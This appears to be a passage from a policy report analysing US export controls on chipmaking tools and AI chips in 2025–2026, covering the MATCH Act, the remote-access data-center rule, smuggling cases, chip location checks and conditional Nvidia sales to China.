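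The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sets out the following sequence:

1. Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State Departments list the machines and Chinese plants that the act covers. They start negotiating with supplier countries immediately, and brief Congress on the talks, including possible incentives, within 90 days.
2. By day 150, the Commerce Department applies the controls to American-made machines throughout China. The two departments also certify, country by country, whether each ally has adopted controls with the same practical effect.
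3. They can extend the certification deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and the Defense and Energy Departments agree.
4. If an ally has not matched the controls, diplomacy has failed and more delay would materially undermine American security, Commerce must extend American controls to that country's machines. It can do so directly or by restricting what the manufacturer does with essential American components.
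5. Commerce can lift the controls once the ally adopts equivalent ones, and must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened them.

The fourth step includes servicing, which the bill defines to cover repairs, spare-part installation, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. An engineer in Veldhoven who advises SMIC by video call would therefore need an American license.

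The text that the House committee approved, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies more time but leaves American officials less discretion when that time runs out.

| | House committee text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
| When American controls follow | Automatically, unless officials certify that all supplier countries have matched | When officials find that a country has not matched, diplomacy has failed and delay would harm security |
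| Licenses for new machines | Presumption of denial | Policy of denial |
| Licenses for servicing | Required; officials must later certify that the presumption of denial applies | Required, with a policy of denial |
| DUV machines | Defined through entries on the US control list | All immersion machines |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | None |

The Senate text triggers the controls only if officials find that a few more months of talks would do material harm. The House text requires no such finding. It also forbids the Commerce Department from using the extension to accept weaker allied rules, and orders BIS to send is-informed letters to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers.

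Both texts target tools that China cannot yet make well enough for itself. Under the Senate's definition, China and the other countries of concern would have to produce enough of a tool to meet 75 percent of their own demand, and chipmakers elsewhere would have to consider it at least as good as the market leader's. The Senate text covers immersion lithography by name, so this test does not apply to it.

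### Whether the bill entered the defense act

The MATCH Act's sponsors sought to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, an annual law that Congress has passed for more than half a century. Three House committee chairmen called for this on November 12 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

By December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the measure in the defense act, but they had not released the final text and Congress had not passed the act. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's Bloomberg article *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Some press accounts give the deadline for allies as the Senate's 150 days,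 and others as the House's eight months.

The negotiators had made one concession to toolmakers. Eastland reports that they had replaced an outright ban on servicing existing machines with a requirement to get an American license. If BIS presumes denial when it reviews applications, as expected under the House text, the requirement might work much like a ban.

The defense act could also fail for unrelated reasons. Twelve senators wanted leaders to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*.

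### The sponsors' case

Supporters of the bill argue that American companies lose sales to foreign competitors while China gets the machines anyway. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, says the bill would close the gap between American and allied controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says Beijing will use foreign machines to build its own industry and then drive ASML out of the market.

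Moolenaar's committee found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers raised their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. This is good evidence that the controls did not stop China from equipping its factories, but weaker evidence that foreign companies took business from American ones, because the total includes American sales. Some of the growth probably came from Chinese buyers stocking up before the next round of controls.

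A better argument for the sponsors' countrywide control is that many existing American controls depend on whether a plant makes advanced chips, which an exporter may find hard to establish. BIS has had to warn exporters about plants for older chips that order equipment designed for advanced ones, and about buildings physically connected to an advanced production line. A countrywide control would make these questions less important, because a machine would need a license wherever in China it went.

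The drawback of a countrywide control is that it also restricts factories that make only older chips. China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which are common in cars and consumer electronics. It could not expand that output without new DUV machines. The White House reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips. That would be difficult to do by listing machines, because the same immersion machine can make both older and advanced chips.

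American manufacturers have not backed a bill meant partly to help them. In October the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council and the chip equipment association SEMI asked Senate leaders to reconsider the export control amendments, warning that technical definitions in a statute go out of date. BIS's experience supports this warning. Its 2022 definition of advanced memory relied on the spacing of circuit features, but BIS had to replace that measure within about two years because manufacturers could add memory by stacking layers without shrinking the features.

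Opponents and supporters also disagree about how a deadline affects negotiations. Amuse on X argues that a president who must demand equivalent controls cannot accept a different bargain that might serve the United States better, such as an immediate Dutch halt to servicing at a few advanced plants in exchange for continued sales to older ones. Supporters reply that the Dutch will take the threat more seriously if the president must carry it out. Both effects are plausible. The Senate text leaves some room for a bargain because it calls for the same practical effect rather than identical rules, but an agreement that knowingly spared older factories would be hard to reconcile with that standard.

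### The Dutch, French and Commission replies

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding which sales can go ahead. It already requires licenses for certain DUV machines and prefers to judge applications one by one. Under the MATCH Act, the United States could stop a sale that the Netherlands had approved. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government called this reach unacceptable between partners. On November 25, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing that the Netherlands was working to stop the bill from passing. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has also complained of a double standard, since the United States still allows American companies to sell advanced AI chips to China.

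Other Europeans backed the Dutch position in the following days. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on November 30 that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." In Paris on December 2, Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise," and President Emmanuel Macron said, without naming Washington, that Europe must show solidarity with a member state under economic pressure. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, presented these statements as signs of a rift in the Western alliance.

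Šefčovič also said that European controls are effective and that "there is no leakage." This may be true of illegal exports, but the sponsors are complaining about legal ones. Chinese companies bought most of their DUV machines either with the Dutch government's permission or when none was required.

The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that all EU instruments remained available but that France would not "react impulsively." The EU has two laws designed for such disputes. One, the Blocking Statute of 1996, forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex and allows them to recover damages those laws cause. The Commission can add laws to the annex, as it did in 2018 with American sanctions on Iran. Many large European companies left Iran anyway, because they could not risk losing access to the United States.

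The statute would make ASML's position even harder. The company develops and makes DUV light sources in San Diego, so Washington could withhold a component the machines need. If the Commission listed the MATCH Act under the statute, ASML would have to either break European law or lose American parts, unless the Commission authorized it to comply with the act.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, which took effect in 2023, targets the foreign government instead. If a qualified majority of EU governments finds that another country is using economic pressure to force a policy change, and talks fail, the EU can respond with tariffs, limits on public contracts and other restrictions. This avoids trapping ASML between two laws, but it could start a wider trade conflict. European governments want to preserve their 2025 Turnberry trade deal with President Trump, under which they are still waiting for some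 relief on steel and aluminum tariffs. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, drawing on Politico, reports that Šefčovič privately asked trade ministers to be discreet.

The Commission also found nobody in the White House willing to take responsibility for the bill. American officials told it that the bill was Congress's initiative, according to a European official in the same account. Ricketts rejected changes to protect European industry. Jetten planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. If the bill passes, Sjoerdsma intends to ask the administration not to enforce it.

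Japan has been quieter, although the bill would also cover Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron. Digi24 reports that Japanese officials and companies worry about the bill's breadth and hope lobbying will remove its harshest provisions. China adopted decrees in 2026 under which foreign companies risk heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China might therefore punish a toolmaker that stopped servicing a Chinese customer's machines on American orders.

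### How much ASML sells to China

ASML's sales to Chinese customers were about €9.52 billion in 2025, or 29.1 percent of total net sales, according to its annual report as quoted by Global Times. The company expects the share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026. aktiencheck.de's *ASML Aktie* gives ASML's forecast for total 2026 sales as €44 to 45 billion, so 20 percent would be roughly €9 billion. The share is falling because sales elsewhere are growing quickly while sales to China are nearly steady.

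Another common figure for China's share in 2025 is 33 percent, which IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives as a share of total revenue. That is too high for total revenue, but it fits sales of machines without servicing. ASML earned about €24.5 billion from machines that year, and 33 percent of that is about €8.1 billion. The remaining €1.4 billion of Chinese sales would then be servicing, close to the $1 billion to $1.5 billion that press reports usually give.

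ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent, according to IO+. On 2025 sales that would be at least €4.6 billion, more than half of what ASML earned from servicing worldwide, so the estimate must also include lost machine sales. JPMorgan expects the proposed controls to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. Strong demand elsewhere might soften the loss, but customers are short of EUV machines in particular, and a canceled order for a DUV machine does not give ASML another EUV machine to sell.

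### Would a ban speed up Chinese substitutes?

Dassen said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would accelerate China's development of rival technology. ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, but there is some evidence for it. The broker Bernstein, cited by Hindustan Times, estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment sales in China rose from less than 10 percent in 2021 to more than 25 percent in 2026. The United States and its allies tightened their controls several times over that period.

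The timing does not prove that the controls caused the rise. China had been trying to build an independent chip industry for decades, and its government was already subsidizing toolmakers. The controls probably gave Chinese factories another reason to try local machines that they would once have rejected, but Bernstein's figure cannot separate this from the effect of the subsidies. The figure also combines all types of equipment, and comparing controlled tools with those that China could still import freely would be a better test.

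China has barely begun to replace imported lithography machines with its own. VietTimes puts its output of DUV machines at about five a year, compared with the more than 340 it has imported from ASML. Even at ten times that output, China would need about seven years to replace them. A ban on new machines would therefore restrict Chinese expansion well before local suppliers could meet demand. The effect may not be immediate, since CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough equipment for three years of growth.

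A servicing ban would work sooner, because repeated exposure depends on precise alignment. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. The ban might also give Chinese engineers their best chance to learn how the machines work. A lithography veteran quoted in Hindustan Times under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein expects that the abandoned machines would pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

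ASML's claim is therefore believable as a long-term forecast, but it is a weak reason to think that a ban would fail in the next few years. It is uncertain how many years a ban would gain the United States and how much it would reduce ASML's research budget, which Chinese sales help to fund. The case for a ban also depends on how soon AI makes a lead in computing power matter. A supporter who expects the next three years of computing power to be decisive can accept a stronger Chinese toolmaker in 2035, while ASML has to plan to compete with it.

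## AI chips in third countries: the 2025 tier rule and the 2026 data center rule

Controls on chipmaking machines limit how many AI chips China can produce. They do not stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in other countries over the internet or smuggling them into China. Since January 2025 the United States has written two rules to deal with this. The first rationed chips by country, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it. The second took effect on November 19, 2026, and depends on who uses a data center's computing power.

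### The three tiers of January 2025

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would require a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, and to send the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS argued that Chinese companies had been buying restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and that even exports to allies carried some risk of theft or diversion. It also wanted trusted foreign companies to have plenty of chips, because they might find uses for AI that American firms would not.

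Exceptions to the worldwide license requirement divided countries into three tiers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the 18 favored partners, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains the license policy for all other countries.

| Tier | Countries | Terms for AI chips |
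|---|---|---|
| Favored | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | No license needed |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then a policy of denial |
| Embargoed | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo | Presumption of denial for any quantity |

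Each middle-tier country could receive the equivalent of 49,901 H100 chips through 2027, according to Bangkok Post's *Tech sector braces for new US export rules*. That is about 790 million TPP. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

Larger buyers could apply for an approval that exempted them from the cap. A middle-tier company with a "national" approval could obtain more than six times the computing power the rule otherwise allowed its whole country, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). American companies and some from allied countries could seek a "universal" approval to build data centers almost anywhere if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries.

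A national cap gives buyers a reason to hurry, since each company's order leaves fewer chips for the others. The Thai cloud provider Siam AI told Bangkok Post in the spring of 2025 that it had ordered its chips and rushed to import them before the May 15 compliance date. It was also considering a data center in a favored country if Washington tightened the limits further.

The tiers split the European Union, with ten members in the favored group and 17 outside it, although goods circulate freely inside the single market. The European Commission said on the day of the announcement that it was concerned about the restrictions on some member states, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk.

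Supporters of Israel were angrier. *What the rule says and Biden means*, an opinion column in JNS, complained that Israel, where Nvidia has 3,300 employees, would need permission to use chips it helped develop. The column treated the ranking as a deliberate insult and correctly predicted that the rule would probably never apply.

### What the Trump administration offered instead

On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The agency said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it.

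The announcement left it unclear whether the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad still applied, and BIS did not confirm that it did until May 31, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains that the requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule, and BIS had suspended only the controls based on a chip's destination.

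By then a year had passed. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips went to Chinese companies abroad in that time. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

President Trump's main alternative to the tiers was to promote American exports. An executive order in July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, under which the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign customers. A package includes chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for areas such as health care or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help.

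Each package must comply with export controls, so the program does not exempt anyone from licensing. It differs from the Diffusion Rule mainly in its aim. The Biden administration wanted to limit how much computing power most countries could accumulate, while the Trump administration wanted those countries to build on American technology before they could choose Chinese systems. A country that buys a package may get help with financing but is not guaranteed any number of chips.

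The Commerce Department also drafted a replacement rule that sorted orders by size instead of by country. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes the draft, which the department withdrew in March 2026:

- Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would have received quick approval.
- Medium-sized projects would have needed clearance before applying for a license, and the buyer would have had to admit American inspectors.
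- A company planning 200,000 or more in one country would have needed an agreement between the two governments and would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure.

An American official told Reuters that the proposal had never got beyond an early draft. But the administration was already making deals of this kind with individual Persian Gulf states. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly had to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home.

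In January 2025 the Emirates were in the capped middle tier with Singapore, but they now have much better terms than Singapore does. In July 2026 BIS moved the country into a group of close partners and let its government and certain companies receive AI chips without a license, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). BIS cited the country's military partnership with the United States, its promise to prevent diversion and its investment commitments. The November rule kept the July terms. According to Legal 500, a shipment needs no license if BIS has approved the recipient and every end user in advance, and BIS presumes approval for most other shipments.

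### How Chinese companies came to rent chips abroad

A company in Shanghai that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can rent time on them in Malaysia. American law allowed this for years, under advice that BIS gave in 2009 and repeated in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

As the chip controls tightened, demand moved to China's neighbors. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the world's ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies used some of those chips to train leading models. In an interview in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation cites a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model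 on GB300 servers in Thailand.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, takes these figures from Nikkei Asia and does not explain how the institute calculated them. The projections predate the new rule, so they are better read as a guess at what would have happened without it.

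The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports a second estimate, from people in the data center industry, that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. This capacity is measured in electricity, some of which must power ordinary servers that no export rule covers. Malaysian law has not required data centers to reveal their customers, so nobody can check the estimate against official records.

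### The 12 million TPP threshold

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if the exporter knows the data center will give companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to a large amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s.

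National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 223 of its B300s, would exceed the threshold. Four racks of the GB300 system, with 72 chips each, are enough. Since BIS fixed the threshold in TPP, the permitted number of chips will keep falling as Nvidia makes faster ones.

The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a single buyer import each year without a license, and it is far too low for training a leading model from scratch. The maximum speed of 758 H100s is about 750 quadrillion operations per second. Large training runs typically achieve perhaps 40 percent of the maximum, so a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. The rule will therefore affect Chinese companies that only adapt a model or run one for their customers. BIS appears to intend this, since it describes its target as computing power for training or running advanced models.

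BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. Exporters cannot use license exceptions. The control also covers American-owned data centers abroad, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. A Shanghai company could therefore rent 10,000 chips in Virginia without triggering this rule, but renting 800 in Malaysia would trigger it.

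An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting chips between buildings that work as a single system. If it provides a Chinese company with 400 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, and another 400 in Indonesia, the two sites count together when they share resources and workloads over a network as one system. A digital connection is enough, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

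### Checking the customer's customers

The exporter has to find out whom the data center serves. BIS expects the exporter to get information about the operator's customer checks, including whether people or companies in an embargoed country own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the operator will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

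Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a data center rents chips to an intermediary, such as a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it. The server seller would then need to know about a contract between two companies it has never dealt with.

A data center operator that installs chips for local customers and later begins renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies also needs a license, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips.

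Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions." Legal 500 points out that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but receives no answer. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition such an operator would be violating, so it is hard to tell what the license would authorize.

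The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content to users. A Chinese online retailer can rent any number of chips in Singapore to decide which shoes to show a shopper, as long as BIS receives the required report. But the exemption covers only systems designed and used exclusively for recommendations, so the retailer's system would no longer qualify if it also wrote product descriptions.

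BIS also claims that some of this renting was already illegal. The 2023 control covers chips exported "for" a company headquartered in China, and BIS now says this has always included chips for a data center where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. National Law Review mocks the interpretation as a retroactive ban, because the 2023 rule did not mention rented computing and BIS's published advice suggested that renting was allowed.

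Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 percent of their services, according to The Straits Times, and may have anticipated the older control's 50 percent line. The limit would keep a partner below that line but gives little protection under the new control. In a data center with 10,000 H100s, a 49 percent share is 4,900 chips, more than six times the new control's threshold.

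The dispute over BIS's power to regulate computing services may end up in court. Fedasiuk told Hindustan Times that the Commerce Department's lawyers once concluded that it did not have this power. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant this power, by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill had not become law when BIS acted. BIS's announcement also said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing the rule.

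### Five countries that need licenses for every buyer

A separate part of the rule requires a license for any shipment of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion," and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Fedasiuk calls Brazil the outlier and suggests that Washington may have chosen it because it has a lot of computing power and weaker rules on disclosing who controls a company.

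Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on secure AI supply chains with the United States on November 15, and BIS released the rule the next day. Membership in the Pax Silica coalition evidently does not protect a government from new American controls or give it much say in them.

Exporters do not need the new license for these five countries if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. They must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, products, quantities and dates. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. A consultant quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* expects delays of months for new projects, and thinks the rule will hit operators with Chinese-owned customers hardest. In Singapore, he also expects it to affect traders who re-export chips and servers, and anyone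 who wants to own chips, such as telephone companies, research institutes and government AI projects. Those that rent from an American provider will be less affected.

The license policy also puts pressure on governments. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how effective the destination country's export controls are and how well that country's officials cooperate on enforcement. It warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under American rules. In 2024, BIS offered license waivers to countries that matched its controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, but it relies more on threats for AI chips.

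### The chip designer test, and why it affects Israel

Chinese companies can also get advanced chips by designing their own and having a foreign factory make them. In January 2025 BIS told chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted AI processors unless they could show otherwise. The November rule makes that presumption harder to disprove.

Factories now need a license to ship such a chip to any destination if BIS classes it as an AI processor and its designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized." BIS approves designers individually. Authorized status depends partly on where a company is headquartered, and according to Holland & Knight, only designers from Taiwan and two groups of countries with close ties to the United States can get it. Israel is in neither group, so an Israeli designer without individual approval faces immediate disruption,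 even though Israel helped found Pax Silica. Designers have until December 31, 2026, to apply for approval, a deadline BIS (2026) extended in April.

The rule also removes two ways for a factory to show that a chip is harmless if the chip's designer is in China, any of the five newly restricted countries or certain others. According to National Law Review (2026), factories have to check both where the designer is and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

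The presumption covers chips made with 16- or 14-nanometer technology or better. That technology is about a decade old and common in phones, televisions and cars. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, a Tom's Hardware article citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC held back several shipments to Chinese and other customers while it checked whether they complied. Some of these delays may be short, because a factory can resume shipping once it has the right documents. Start-ups without a compliance department will probably take longest to provide those documents.

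### Megaspeed and the size of the smuggling trade

Unlike renting, smuggling moves the chips to China, usually through a buyer in a third country that gives a false destination. The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore. It allegedly helped divert Nvidia chips to China while claiming to install them in Southeast Asian data centers. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

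In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service began investigating Megaspeed and other companies over possible false declarations about server purchases. American officials inspected Megaspeed's site that June. The United States later blacklisted several Megaspeed affiliates and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba.

Tom's Hardware reports suspicions that the former executive helped divert $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and claims by unnamed sources that smugglers took 1.5 million Nvidia processors. It does not explain how either figure was calculated. The two figures cannot describe the same chips, because $7.5 billion divided by 1.5 million is $5,000 each, a small fraction of the price of Nvidia's advanced processors. The 1.5 million figure may cover many smugglers over several years, or it may be wrong.

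The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated a lower figure. Its 2025 study found that smugglers had probably brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to extrapolate from the cases that reporters and investigators happen to uncover.

Nvidia's sales figures for Singapore show how much business passes through the country on paper. They are sometimes taken as evidence of smuggling, but they are little help in estimating how many chips end up in China. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its global revenue to Singapore in 2025, but only 1 percent of the chips operated there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most of the chips never enter the country,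 because suppliers send them straight to their final destinations. Companies often bill through a regional office, so a gap like this is normal.

### How Singapore, Malaysia and China responded

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but Wong said after the November announcement that it would act against businesses that used Singapore to evade them and would help American officials carry out checks. He said the government knows how data centers in Singapore use their advanced chips. Singapore and the United States agreed on November 17 to work on arrangements for trusted Singaporean users. A few days earlier, Singaporean authorities had complained that they received little information or help from the Americans during the 2025 investigation.

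Malaysia introduced its own controls before the new American rule. Since July 14, 2025, companies have needed a Malaysian permit to export American-made AI chips or move them through the country, and they must notify the government at least 30 days ahead, according to Profit's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025). The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* argues that the requirement effectively made Malaysia an extension of the American control system.

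One weakness of the permit is that Malaysia does not require a license to import AI chips, so its officials have no import records to check exports against. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament on December 1. He asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's customers. In November, he had said that he had seen no documents proving that data center tenants re-exported chips, but without import records the government might not have such documents.

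To collect the missing information, Malaysia plans to require data centers to report how much electricity they use and how many American-controlled chips they import, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to introduce a data center bill in 2027. Some operators may be unable to say much about who uses the chips. Those that provide only the building, power and cooling often cannot see what their tenants' customers do, and confidentiality agreements prevent others from naming clients.

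Johari told operators that anyone who wants American chips must follow American rules, and said he would inform all 117 approved data center projects once Washington had officially explained the requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). The Malaysian government has also promised to tell operators not to host or serve the blacklisted companies.

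Malaysia has more to lose than its neighbors. Data centers and cloud services accounted for over a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The bank CIMB estimates that in the worst case, the rule could reduce the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. This case assumes a six-month disruption to data centers and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. The loss would be modest for an economy that has been growing at about 5 percent a year, but painful for companies that built data centers for Chinese tenants.

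China's foreign ministry responded to the rule by accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security, and its commerce ministry warned of damage to chip supply chains and hinted at retaliation, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*.

### Chips that report where they are

Some members of Congress want to use technology to solve Malaysia's difficulty in tracking chips. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved somewhere unauthorized or tampered with. The bill would also require a study of further security mechanisms.

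One proposed method of checking a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent must have come from within 1,000 kilometers. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometers away, so it could not pass for a chip in a local data center unless someone had extracted its key.

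The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposes the bill. SIA (2026) called the mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible, and warned that they could undermine foreign customers' trust in American chips. Nvidia has argued that building outside controls into a processor would give hackers something to exploit. This objection is stronger against a remote off switch than against a location check, which only requires the chip to answer a message. But foreign buyers may not believe that the US government would stop at location checks, particularly since officials would study what else chips could do under the bill.

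Location checks would help most against smuggling, where the main difficulty is finding out that a chip has moved. They would not help against remote renting, because a chip in Johor rented by a company in Shanghai would still be in Johor.

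## Nvidia's H20 and H200: selling restricted chips to China on conditions

While the United States was trying to close the routes through third countries, it also allowed some direct sales to China. In 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20, a chip built for the Chinese market, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In 2026 it allowed sales of the much faster H200, this time for 25 percent. Few chips of either kind reached Chinese customers, mainly because the Chinese authorities discouraged or blocked purchases.

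### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 around the limits that BIS set in October 2023. The limits combine TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. For a chip as dense as the H20, the license requirement began at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 has 2,368. The limits did not cover memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read its memory, and the H20 has more of it than the H100. That makes the H20 useful for running a finished model, because the processor must reread the model's weights for each piece of text it produces.

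In April 2025 the government closed this gap by telling Nvidia that it now needed a license to export to China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips (Nvidia, 2026). The company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

The government reversed its decision within months. It began reviewing H20 license applications in late July and granted some in August, when the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of the proceeds. By August 27 Nvidia had shipped nothing under the new licenses, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had published no regulation to codify the payment. She estimated that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if "geopolitical"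 issues were resolved, Fortune (2025) reported. H20 sales came to about $50 million, according to TrendForce, so a 15 percent share would be about $7.5 million.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25 percent going to the US government. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes the H200 as roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

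### What the January 2026 rule asks of the seller

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented the H200 decision in its rule of January 15, 2026. Applications receive case-by-case review only if the seller certifies that it meets a list of conditions, or promises to supply the certification before export. Other applications still face a presumption of denial. The policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot use it to sell a new chip designed for China just below the performance limits.

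One condition caps the quantity:

TPP of a chip exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP of the same chip shipped to US customers for use in the United States

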